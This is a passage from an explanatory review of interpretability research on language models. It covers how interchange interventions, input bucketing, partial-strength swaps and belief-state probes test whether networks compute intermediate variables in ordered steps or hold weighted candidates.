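| A and C | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| B and C | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| A and D | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| B and D | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| C and D | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| **IIA** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Mean probability** | **0.50** | **0.50** |

The mean probability is also the same, but the individual probabilities lie at the extremes in one column and near the middle of the range in the other. In the middle column, swaps among A, B and C all succeed, and swaps involving D all fail. In the right-hand column, no three inputs can all be swapped with one another.

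Either measurement can mislead when used alone. Output probabilities can mislead because later layers may turn a narrow lead into a near-certain answer, so a mixture halfway through the network can produce probabilities close to 0 and 1 at the end. The pattern of successful swaps can mislead because the weights in a mixture may depend on the input. If X + Y dominated whenever the numbers were small, swaps among small numbers would succeed and the pattern would resemble the middle column, even though the network held a mixture for every input. The pattern shows which inputs differ, and the full output distributions help show how they differ.

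The choice of score can also matter. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) scored the same swaps in a simplified image classifier in two ways. When each internal unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the two networks gave the same top answer in 67.4% of cases, while a score based on their whole output distributions was 0.578. With milder swaps, which replaced at most a fifth of the units on average, the scores were between 0.94 and 0.99 and did not differ detectably. A middling score therefore depends partly on which swaps the experimenter chose.

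### Different algorithms for different inputs

A single algorithm can't describe a layer if some inputs have finished a step there and others have not. The combined causal models of Pîslar and colleagues therefore assign different algorithms to different groups of inputs. Each input activates only the variables of its group's algorithm, and the other variables take an empty value. Inputs that no algorithm describes well enough are assigned to the trivial model.

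This creates a trade-off between two quantities. Faithfulness is the IIA within the groups. Strength is the share of inputs that receive an algorithm with some internal structure:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but a strength of zero. Strength rises to 1 if every input is assigned to "X + Y first" instead, but faithfulness then depends on how well the network matches that model.

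To find the groups, the researchers build an evaluation graph for each algorithm. Every input is a node, so the addition task has 1,000 nodes and 499,500 pairs. Each pair allows two swaps, with either input as the base. The link between the two inputs has weight 1 if both swaps give the predicted answer, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The IIA of any group of n inputs is then the average weight of its links,

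IIA = 2 × (sum of weights) / (n(n − 1)).

A greedy procedure sorts the inputs by how well they are connected and adds them to a group one at a time while the average stays above a chosen threshold. It does this for each algorithm, keeps the largest group, removes those inputs and repeats the search on the rest. In an example with eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4, one algorithm's group has five inputs and an average of 0.45. The other algorithm has no links among the remaining three inputs, so the strength is 5/8.

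At layer 7 of the addition model, combinations such as Y with X + Y, or Z with Y + Z, covered more inputs than either algorithm alone when the threshold was 0.9 or higher, but not at 0.8. Some gain is expected, so its size is more informative than its presence. The procedure starts with the largest group of inputs for any single algorithm and can only add to it, and the score leaves out swaps between inputs in different groups.

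Pîslar and colleagues report clearer figures for a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates logical expressions of the form OP1(OP2(X) B OP3(Y)). X and Y are true or false, each OP either negates its argument or leaves it unchanged, and B is AND or OR, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible inputs. One algorithm evaluates the expression in brackets and then applies OP1. Another first moves the outer negation inside, so that NOT(NOT X AND Y) becomes X OR NOT Y. They wrote a one-variable model for each quantity that appears in either algorithm and analysed layer 10.

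At perfect faithfulness, no single model covered more than 50% of the inputs. Combining X with OP2(X) raised coverage to 75%, and OP2 with OP1(OP2(X)) raised it to 88%. At a threshold of 0.8, each model covered all the inputs by itself.

A useful baseline for these numbers is the score of an inert location, one that has no effect on the output. Swaps there still give the predicted answer whenever the algorithm predicts no change, which for X is 75% of the time. Base and source have the same X in half of swaps, and when they differ, the answer depends on X only half the time, since "X AND false", for example, is false for either value. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore not very demanding, because an inert location already scores 0.75.

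An inert location, where swaps have no effect, can reach perfect faithfulness on half of the inputs. All 32 inputs in which X is true form a perfect group, because replacing "true" with "true" should change nothing. A second inert location, for OP2(X), would cover half of the remaining inputs and bring the total to 75%. The reported 50% and 75% are therefore no better than the results from inert locations. The reported 88% is better, since two inert locations would reach only 75% for that pair of variables as well. In the addition task, an inert location would cover at most 10% of the 1,000 inputs, because only 100 share a given X and at most 100 share a given X + Y.

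### Sorting inputs into buckets

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li and colleagues use a similar graph to find the inputs on which a moderately successful hypothesis holds. The features those inputs share may reveal a variable that the hypothesis lacks.

The researchers first discard inputs that the network gets wrong, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the hypothesis. In their interchangeability graph, two inputs are linked only if the swap gives the predicted answer in both directions. The hypothesis holds without exception on a clique, which is a set where every pair is linked. Because a few failures would break up an otherwise consistent set, the researchers look for quasi-cliques, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. They start a search from each of the ten best-connected inputs, repeatedly add the input that leaves the set densest, and use the largest set they find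 as the target bucket. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket an unseen input belongs to.

They demonstrate the method on a logic task with a known structure. GPT-2 small receives six tokens and has to decide whether

(a AND b) OR c

is true. Here a means that the third and fifth tokens differ, b that the first and sixth differ, and c that the second and fourth are the same. Each of the three is true half the time. The fine-tuned model was right on 99.7% of test inputs. Li and colleagues pretended to know nothing about the structure and searched only for the final answer. At one position in layer 7, DAS found a direction that matched the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78.

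The target bucket consisted mainly of inputs for which "a AND b" was false. On those inputs the final answer equals c, so a location that holds only c looks the same as one that holds the answer. The size of the score fits this explanation. Suppose the location holds exactly c, and a, b and c are independent. "a AND b" is false for both inputs in 9/16 of pairs and true for both in 1/16, and in all of these the swap gives the predicted answer. In the other 6/16 it does so half the time. The expected IIA is therefore 10/16 + 3/16 = 81%, close to the measured value. The score was partial because the location held the wrong variable, not because a step was half finished.

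The researchers then treated "a AND b" as a separate variable and searched again. DAS found a near-perfect match for it at another position in layer 7 and a weaker one at an earlier position in layer 5. When they sorted the inputs by swaps at the weaker location, the buckets differed in whether a was true. The two rounds had led from the final answer to "a AND b" and then to a. The result also favours the intended formula over (a OR c) AND (b OR c), which gives the same answers but never computes "a AND b".

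### Entity binding and factual recall

In the second test case, entity binding, a model must keep track of which things belong together. The prompt lists ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", then asks for a name, a container or a drink from one of them. A common hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the right statement in the list and then fetches the answer from there. Li and colleagues tested this hypothesis on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, with 512 prompts that the model answered correctly. Only 24% of the pairs had links. The target bucket consisted mostly of prompts about the first three statements and the last one, while questions about the middle of the list fell outside it.

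A classifier that used only the statement's position selected a set of unseen prompts with an IIA of 90%. A second classifier, which selected a set with an IIA of 98%, used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Position therefore explains much of the boundary between prompts where the hypothesis holds and prompts where it fails, but something else in the model's state also has an effect.

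Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already studied this type of task and found that the model combines position, the word in the question, and a direct pointer to the answer. They designed swaps for which each of these three signals predicts a different answer, then compared the model's whole output distribution with what each account predicts, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. For lists of 20 statements, a weighted combination of the three signals scored 0.95 on average. Position alone, with one settled value, scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for spreading the probability evenly over all the answers.

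In the middle of the list, position determined only about 20% of the answers outright. Many of the other answers came from statements close to the predicted one, so the position signal there was blurred rather than missing. This looks like a mixture whose weights depend on the input. Position has the most influence near the ends of the list, where the swaps succeed, and less in the middle, where the other two signals matter more. A graph that records only success or failure shows this difference in strength as a split between two kinds of input.

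The evidence for a mixture is also incomplete, because each distribution that Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted is an average over 150 swaps. Within an average, a given signal points to the same statement in every swap, so differences in position cannot produce the spread. But the words still vary, and some individual runs may have more concentrated distributions than the average.

For the third test case, Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama 3.1 8B that holds the language people speak in a city, separately from its country, continent and other attributes. They used a version of DAS designed to change one attribute while leaving the others alone. The resulting subspace had an IIA of only 14.3% on cities not used in training, and about 10% of the pairs had links. The dense buckets consisted of English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, with an IIA of about 98% in each.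 Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace has collapsed into a few coarse language groups and does not represent language in general.

An inert subspace would produce the same buckets. If London and Sydney exchange their languages, both should still have English, so the swap succeeds as long as it does no damage. A high IIA within a bucket is evidence for a variable only if the hypothesis predicts that some swaps inside the bucket will change the answer. The buckets in the three tasks differ in this respect:

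| Task | What the inputs in the bucket share | Should swaps inside it ever change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, first round | "a AND b" is false | Yes, whenever c differs |
| Logic, first round | "a AND b" is true | No, the answer is always "true" |
| Logic, second round | a is false | No, "a AND b" is always false |
| Entity binding | The question is about statement 1, 2, 3 or 10 | Yes, whenever the position differs |
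| Factual recall | English is spoken | No |
| Factual recall | Spanish is spoken | No |

The results on entity binding and the first logic bucket are therefore real successes for the hypothesis on some of its inputs. The language buckets mainly show that the search failed to find a usable variable. In the second round of the logic task, the bucket alone is weak evidence. A separate search provides better evidence, because it found the variable a at the same location as the weaker match for "a AND b".

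### When a split is a discovery

If a procedure selects inputs because their swaps succeeded, the success rate on those inputs will be high. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) took precautions against this in an early study, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They examined whether BERT, an earlier language model from Google, handles negation with a two-step algorithm. The algorithm determines how two words are related, then reverses the relation if the sentence contains "not", since "dance" implies "move" but "not move" implies "not dance". The researchers swapped the state at one location between all pairs of 2,678 examples, about seven million swaps, and looked for sets of examples on which every swap matched the algorithm.

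The four largest sets the researchers found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. The largest contains less than 4% of the data, partly because a single failed swap was enough to exclude an example. But the researchers checked that many swaps within each set changed the model's answer, which rules out the possibility that the swaps succeeded only because the location had no effect. They also calculated that if swaps had random effects, the expected number of such sets with more than 20 examples would be below 10⁻⁸. The largest set contained only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the data, so its examples were somewhat related in meaning.

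A chance baseline also exists for quasi-cliques. Balister, Bollobás and colleagues (2018), in *Dense Subgraphs in Random Graphs*, proved how large the biggest one is likely to be when each pair of n nodes has a link with probability p, independently of the others. For a required density γ, its size is close to

(2/α) × [ln n − ln ln n + ln(eα/2)] + ½, where α = γ ln(γ/p) + (1 − γ) ln((1 − γ)/(1 − p)).

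For the entity-binding task, n = 512, p = 0.24 and γ = 0.98, which gives about 8 prompts. If the ten positions were equally common, a bucket with most of the prompts from four of them would contain close to 200, far too many to be due to chance.

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally likely to have a link, which is rarely true of real inputs. *Quasi-cliques in inhomogeneous random graphs* (2020) shows that when the probabilities vary, the size depends mainly on the highest probability. With p = 0.8, the formula for equal probabilities already gives about 38. A bucket of a few dozen inputs could therefore arise by chance if some inputs tolerate swaps better than others, so a cautious researcher would compare the bucket's size with the higher figure.

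Searching for a location also makes a high score by chance more likely. Pîslar and colleagues trained 36 alignments for each partial sum, one for every combination of layer and subspace size. Asiaee points out that ordinary error margins are too narrow for the best of many candidates, and suggests dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. By the simplest bound in that paper, estimating IIA to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 independent swaps for a single alignment and 1,455 for the best of 36. This correction accounts for chance in the sampling of swaps, but cannot show that the hypothesis has the right structure.

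A split is more convincing if it predicts something beyond the swaps that produced it. In the logic task, the first split suggested that the network computes "a AND b" separately, and a new search then found that variable with near-perfect accuracy at a different location. The split in the entity-binding task also held on new prompts and could be described in terms of position. For the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues report how many inputs each algorithm covers, but not what those inputs have in common or whether the grouping holds for swaps outside the graph. The task has only 1,000 possible inputs, which leaves little new data for testing the grouping, but a grouping that followed a simple rule, such as "X is at most 3", would be less likely to arise by chance.

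Predicting which bucket a new input belongs to doesn't help if the buckets are uninformative. In the factual recall task, the classifier assigned unseen cities to the right bucket 90% of the time. Since the buckets correspond to English, Spanish and everything else, it could do so by recognising a city's language from the model's internal state, even if the subspace DAS found has no influence on the answer.

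## One settled value or several weighted candidates

A person asked for the first letter of the colour of a banana thinks of "yellow" and then of "y". The question has two hops, or factual lookups, and the unstated colour that links them is the bridge entity. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) proposes that yellow, brown and green are all active in a language model's middle layers, rather than one settled colour, and that the second lookup works on all of them at once, activating y, b and g in proportion to how active each colour is.

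### Scores for every candidate

Their main experiment used 6,547 prompts of 14 types, each asking for a fact about the country where a celebrity was born, such as its calling code. They applied the logit lens to every layer of four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and recorded the scores of all 117 countries that occur as bridge entities. For each question type and layer, they then fitted a matrix Q that predicts the scores of all the final answers:

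scores of final answers at the last layer ≈ Q × scores of the 117 countries at layer l.

The map Q depends on the type of question but not on the person. On held-out prompts, the mean R², the share of the variation in the final scores that Q accounts for, was above 0.5 from about two thirds of the way through the network. For the first digit of the calling code, R² reached 0.86 at layer 25 of Llama 2 13B. On average, the middle-layer scores for the countries predicted the final answers better than the middle-layer scores for the answers themselves did.

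A high R² is equally consistent with a single settled value. If the network picked exactly one country for each prompt, each column of Q could hold that country's answer, and the prediction could be perfect. The order of the runners-up is more informative, though a single value could explain it too. Shalev and colleagues ranked the countries by score and matched each with its correct final answer. On average, the final answers were ranked in much the same order as the countries. But the logit lens compares a single vector with the vectors of all tokens, so a state that holds only "France" will also give Belgium a fairly high score if the two countries have similar vectors, and Paris may raise the score of Brussels in the same way.

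The researchers also invented 100 people, about whom the models could have learned nothing in training. The matrices fitted on real celebrities still worked for them, with a mean R² above 0.3 and 0.61 for calling codes in Llama 2 13B. The link between countries and answers therefore doesn't depend on the model having learned the right country.

Shalev and colleagues state that they did not test direct causation. A name could activate a country and a calling code separately, without any lookup from one to the other. An intervention can rule this out. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a later study of models that process both images and text, intervened on 40 questions that start from a picture of a national flag. It reports that changing the parts of the internal state related to the country could redirect the final answer, and that changing the parts related to the capital as well gave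 better control. The bridge entity therefore affects the answer. But the study counted which answers came out, which leaves open whether other countries also carried some weight.

### What a swap does to the runners-up

Suppose a network gives yellow a weight of 0.70, brown 0.20 and green 0.10 when asked about a banana. If the second lookup works on all three, the output is y with probability 0.70, b with 0.20 and g with 0.10. A network with one settled value would pass only "yellow" to the second lookup and output y.

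An experimenter now copies the colour from another question into this one. The numbers in the table are invented, and for simplicity the second lookup makes no errors.

| Source | Colours in the source | Prediction with one settled value | Prediction with weighted candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | red 0.60, green 0.30, yellow 0.10 | r 1.00 | r 0.60, g 0.30, y 0.10 |
| Fire engine | red 0.95, yellow 0.05 | r 1.00 | r 0.95, y 0.05 |
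| Old banana | yellow 0.40, brown 0.35, black 0.25 | y 1.00 | b 0.60, y 0.40 |

For the tomato and the fire engine, both hypotheses predict r as the top answer. IIA counts only the top answer, so it records two successes whichever hypothesis is true. Comparing the full output distributions would distinguish them. Real networks rarely give any answer a probability of exactly 1, and a network with one settled colour might give other answers some probability because its second lookup is unreliable. But those probabilities would depend only on the colour "red", so the tomato and the fire engine would have to produce the same distribution, whereas with weighted candidates they produce different ones.

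The old banana is an exception because brown and black share a first letter, so their weights add up. Yellow is the strongest colour but b is the strongest letter, so the one-value hypothesis would fail even when measured by IIA. But in a dataset where the strongest candidate nearly always leads to the strongest final answer, that hypothesis can reach an IIA close to 1 even if the network holds several weighted candidates.

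### Swapping at partial strength

A second way to tell the hypotheses apart is to swap only part of the difference between source and base. With the subspace R from DAS, the new state is

h(λ) = h(base) + λ R Rᵀ [h(source) − h(base)],

where λ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, the ordinary swap. If the weights blend in proportion, a half-strength swap from the tomato into the banana gives y 0.40, r 0.30, g 0.20 and b 0.10. The top answer changes from y to r at λ ≈ 0.58, but the probabilities move steadily the whole way. A network that rounds to one colour would keep answering y up to some threshold and then switch to r.

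Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found both abrupt and gradual changes. They blended the states of two prompts at the last position after the first layer, in 50 even steps, and measured how far the network's final state moved. For two prompts about a house, one ending with "very" and the other with "in", the final state hardly changed except for a jump near the middle. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost linearly. Untrained models also responded almost linearly, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models.

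Neither a jump nor a smooth change in the output is enough on its own to show whether a network stores one settled value or several weighted candidates. A jump may only mean that later layers have sharpened a mixture. If later layers read the subspace linearly, a half-strength swap will give a half-and-half output even in a network that stores only single values on ordinary inputs. A convincing test therefore needs inputs for which the correct intermediate result is a distribution, and a prediction of the exact probabilities that should follow from it.

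### Networks that store probabilities

Hidden Markov models provide such inputs. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An observer who sees only the symbols cannot always know the current state, but can calculate a probability for each one. This distribution is the belief state. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, the symbol x changes it to

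η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**),

where entry (i, j) of T(x) is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j, and **1** is a column of ones.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 1, 0, 1 updates as follows:

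| Symbols seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The intermediate result is spread over several candidates at first and becomes certain after three symbols.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a different process with three hidden states, whose possible belief states form a fractal pattern when plotted. A linear map from the 64-dimensional residual stream recovered the pattern in detail. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, a linear map no longer recovered the pattern. For a second process, in which the third bit of each group is the XOR of two random bits, they could recover the belief states from the combined states of all layers but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered points matched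 distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). These results show that the distribution can be decoded from the network's internal states, but they don't show that the network uses it.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had not been trained on these processes and had to infer them from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then shifted the internal states at the last few positions towards the belief state of a different sequence and compared the model's whole output distribution with the one implied by the new belief. When they did this in the last third of the layers,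 the output often matched the new target about as closely as the unmodified model's output had matched the original one. Shifting the internal states towards a randomly chosen belief state did not have this effect.

The next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so moving the belief also moves any copy of those probabilities that the network stores in the same subspace. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that moving the stored probabilities alone might cause the change in output. They also moved beliefs in directions that leave the next-letter probabilities unchanged and could read the effects in later layers, but they leave open whether this extra information influences later predictions.

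Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, ran the partial-strength test. They trained four-layer transformers on sequences from two processes that respond to each other's symbols. The networks stored their beliefs about the two processes in separate subspaces, so the researchers could change one belief and leave the other alone. They measured the result with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

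share of the gap closed = 1 − KL(output after the swap, target) / KL(output without the swap, target).

The target was the exact distribution Bayes's rule gives for the new combination of beliefs. In the main experiment, full swaps closed about 98% of the gap to this target. At partial strengths, in steps of 0.125, the output followed the Bayesian prediction for the blended belief and closed between 81% and 99% of the gap. At half strength, the output was 16 to 56 times closer to that prediction than to either of the two original ones. Most blended beliefs cannot arise from a real sequence, so the network cannot have learned the right output for each of them separately.

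This evidence has two limits. In the two systems that contained a third kind of process, swaps closed only 69% to 90% of the gap in three cases, and in the fourth the output ended up further from the target than without a swap. Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why. They also made the change after the last layer, where only a normalisation and the conversion into probabilities remain, so the experiment shows that the final step uses a graded belief, but not how that belief would carry through further layers.

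Two other studies support the causal role of such beliefs. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), moving a network's state along a belief direction changed its prediction for an unobserved variable by the amount Bayes's rule prescribes. The model in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) makes recommendations based on a user's preferences. Mixing a state typical of another preference into eight successive layers at half strength changed the recommendations, while a random vector barely changed them. This experiment used one fixed strength and measured which recommendation the model made, so it is stronger evidence that the model uses the belief than that the belief is graded.

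### Several search branches in one vector

A model that writes out its reasoning has to choose one word at a time. In a chain of continuous thought, the model instead feeds its own output vector back in as the next input, without converting it into a word. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that such a vector can hold many branches of a search. Their task is to decide which of two nodes can be reached from a starting node in a directed graph. In their construction for a two-layer transformer, the thought after c steps is

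t(c) = (1/√|V(c)|) × Σ u(v),

where V(c) is the set of nodes reachable within c steps, u(v) is the embedding of node v and the sum runs over V(c). If A leads to B and C, B to D and C to E, the first thought is (A + B + C)/√3 and the second is (A + B + C + D + E)/√5. At each step, attention finds the edges that start from nodes in the current thought and adds the nodes they lead to. The number of steps only has to match the longest distance in the graph, while the best known method with written words may need a number proportional to the square of the number of nodes.

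The trained networks did something similar. With continuous thoughts, a two-layer network solved nearly all the problems, compared with about 75% for a two-layer network that wrote out its steps and 83% for a twelve-layer one. Random guessing would solve 50%. The thought vectors were more similar to reachable nodes than to others, and most similar to nodes on the correct path, so the weights were unequal, unlike those in the proof. At the second step, edges from unreachable nodes received an average attention score of 0.03, edges from reachable nodes 0.71 and edges on the correct path 1.72. The other branches kept some weight even though training had shown the network only the correct path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of training, in which the strength of the network's local search stays bounded, so no single branch takes all the weight.

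It is doubtful that larger language models keep several weighted candidates at once. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) first gave QwQ-32B, a pretrained reasoning model, inputs that averaged the embeddings of several possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. Replacing each average with the single most likely word left the internal states almost unchanged, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.996. But most of these averages already had nearly all their weight on one word. Their mean entropy was 0.18, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two words. In a stricter test, they gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of several words. The spread over candidates collapsed in the last layers of the trained model, but not in a copy with random weights.

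Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also removed the continuous thoughts from networks that had learned to use them. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point in four pretrained models that had been trained further on the task. The final answer had dominated from the first thought in these models, which suggests that they found it before the search was supposed to begin. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% in a two-layer network trained from scratch, whose thoughts gave weight to several neighbouring nodes. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues, who also trained small networks from scratch. The negative results concern thoughts that a model feeds back to itself, so they don't rule out weighted candidates in the middle layers of a single pass, where Shalev and colleagues looked.

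### When a single value fits

In some tasks, models do appear to hold a settled value. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes models that track a state through a series of moves and write down each result. When the experimenters overwrote the internal value at one written result, the model applied the next move to the new value according to the rules of the task. The same change had different effects depending on the next move, as it would for a variable in a program.

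However, the input in this task fully determines the state, so a network that stored a weight for every state would put nearly all the weight on the right one, just as the observer in the table is certain after 1, 0, 1. The two hypotheses are therefore hard to tell apart on tasks with exact intermediate results, including most arithmetic. Sources that leave several candidates open would test them better.

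An intermediate value can also be graded without being spread over several candidates. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) examined recurrent networks that had learned to count objects. Swapping the count worked less well for larger numbers and for numbers further apart, with the IIA falling smoothly in both cases. This pattern would be expected if the network stored the count as an imprecise point on a scale. A half-strength swap between 4 and 8 should then give about 6, whereas a network with weighted candidates should divide the probability between 4 and 8. Both networks respond gradually, but the full distribution distinguishes them.

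### A distribution as one of the steps

Weighted candidates contradict the claim that a variable holds one colour or one country, but the network could still compute in steps, because a distribution can be a variable too. The update rule for belief states is an ordinary sequential algorithm whose variable is a row of probabilities. Zhu and colleagues' search also goes through the graph step by step, although each step handles many nodes at once. Even in Shalev and colleagues' proposal, the network first scores the countries and then uses those scores to compute the scores of the answers.

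Balcells and colleagues argue for such an order. In some of their processes, different belief states lead to the same next-letter probabilities, as in the first and third rows of the table above. A network therefore cannot compute the belief from the probabilities alone, though it can compute the probabilities from the belief. In most of the models, shifting the belief at layers past roughly the first third also changed the next-letter scores that probes could read in later layers.

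Whether a variable holds a settled value or a distribution also depends on how a researcher defines it. The XOR process that Shai and colleagues studied has only 36 possible belief states, so an algorithm could number them and store one number at a time. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a test for simplifications of this kind. The discrete states must predict how the process moves from one state to the next on new data, and interventions on them must have the right effects.

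Allowing distributions makes a hypothesis easier to satisfy. A variable that names one of 117 countries has 117 possible values, while a distribution over them has 116 free numbers. A subspace large enough to hold all of these numbers can also carry much other information. Researchers should therefore fix the rule for getting from the distribution to the output before the experiment. Ehrlich and colleagues did this by calculating their targets from Bayes's rule. Shalev and colleagues fitted Q to the network's own outputs, but they could have fixed much of it in advance from known facts, such as that France's calling code starts with a 3.

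Finding a distribution doesn't show that the network computes it in sequential steps either. The belief state after many symbols is the starting belief multiplied by one matrix for each symbol and then normalised. Matrix multiplication is associative, so a network can combine the matrices in a tree, like the shuffles in the section on parallel computation, and need not derive each belief from the one before. To find out whether it does, an experimenter could change the belief at one position and see whether the beliefs at later positions follow the update rule. The experiments above did not do this. Ehrlich and colleagues changed only the last position, and when Balcells and colleagues changed several positions, they set the belief at each one by hand.

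## Whether earlier steps come before later ones in the layers

A chained question seems to require an order. Someone who knows the facts only one at a time can't name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" before working out who the performer is. In a transformer, the state at a position after layer 10 depends only on what layers 1 to 10 computed there and at earlier positions, so if the second lookup uses the result of the first, the first must happen in an earlier layer. According to the hypothesis of hop-aligned circuits, each lookup, or hop, has its own group of layers in a language model, and the groups follow the order of the hops.

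### Bridge entities before answers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined whether earlier steps come before later ones in the layers of six Llama and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop queries, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and removed those that a model could complete without the song title or without the word "performer". For each model, they then studied 172 to 656 queries that it answered correctly and 202 to 595 that it got wrong even though it could supply each fact separately.

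Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to see which entity a state encodes. It takes the state from one position and layer and inserts it into a second prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. The model then continues the prompt, and if the inserted state encodes John Lennon, the continuation may describe him. They inserted each state at every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time. They counted the entity as readable if at least one continuation named it.

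The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable in correctly answered queries, either at the end of the song title or at the last token of the query.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at the title | Bridge entity at the last token | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
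| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appeared at the title 4 to 9 layers before the answer appeared at the last token. The order is less clear at the last token alone, where in three models the answer became readable before the bridge entity did. Two ordered lookups are still possible, because the last token could receive information about Lennon in a form that Patchscopes doesn't detect. But the bridge entity was readable at the title in only 46% to 75% of the correct queries, so there is no direct sign of a first step in the rest.

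The researchers also prevented the last token from attending to the title in seven neighbouring layers at a time. Together, this test and two kinds of decoding detected important information flowing between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correct queries, mostly in the middle layers. The blocked information might not be the bridge entity, because a model that went straight from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono would also need the title.

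Biran and colleagues suspected that some queries fail because the model finds the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second lookup. They tested this with back-patching, which copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and lets the model continue from there. In 32% to 66% of the failed queries, at least one choice of layers and position produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such choices per position, so a fixed choice would repair fewer queries. If lateness were the main problem, the bridge entity should also become readable later in failed queries than in correct ones. It did in four of the six models, most clearly in Llama 3 8B (layer 11.9 instead of 8.9), but became readable slightly earlier in the other two.

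### One lookup after another in small networks

Stronger evidence for a fixed order comes from small networks trained only on facts and questions that chain them together. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-2 small from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, linked by 20 relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training text contained each individual fact and many of the chained questions. The test questions combined the same facts in new ways.

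In a network trained on four-hop questions, probes could read all four people in the chain at the last token before the answer, but had low accuracy elsewhere. The researchers then replaced the state at that token with its state from another question whose chain differed by only one person. For example, the original chain might run from Jennifer to Robert, Anna, Tom and Maria, while the other question has William in Robert's place. If the network has found Robert but not yet Anna, the swap should make the next lookup start from William instead of Robert. After the network has found Anna, the swap should change little, because the network no longer needs Robert.

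Swapping the first person had the largest effect in layer 1 and little effect in higher layers. Swapping the second person mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and swapping the third and fourth mattered in deeper layers. This pattern is expected if the steps happen in a fixed order. The experiment tests whether the network uses the information as well as whether it can be decoded.

Pretrained models may be less likely to learn this arrangement. The networks needed about 20,000 chained questions to learn two hops, ten times as many for three, and a hundred times as many for four. When training started with short chains and added longer ones, the factor for four hops fell from 100 to 5, and the mechanisms for the early lookups formed first. Yao and colleagues also prove that the minimum depth grows with the number of hops in the worst case. But for a network with the width and number of heads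 of GPT-2 small, and 16-bit numbers, the bound requires a second layer only above about a million hops.

A network can also follow a strict order that a person would not have written down. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a small transformer trained to find paths in a tree. The transformer starts at the goal and climbs one level of the tree per layer, while it processes other parts of the path in parallel. A hypothesis that the network starts at the root would be wrong, even though the network computes in steps.

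### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, answers a two-hop question. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers approximated the model's MLPs with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, traced how the active features influence each other, and grouped them by meaning. In the resulting graph, the features for Dallas activate those for Texas, which combine with the features for "capital" to promote the word "Austin".

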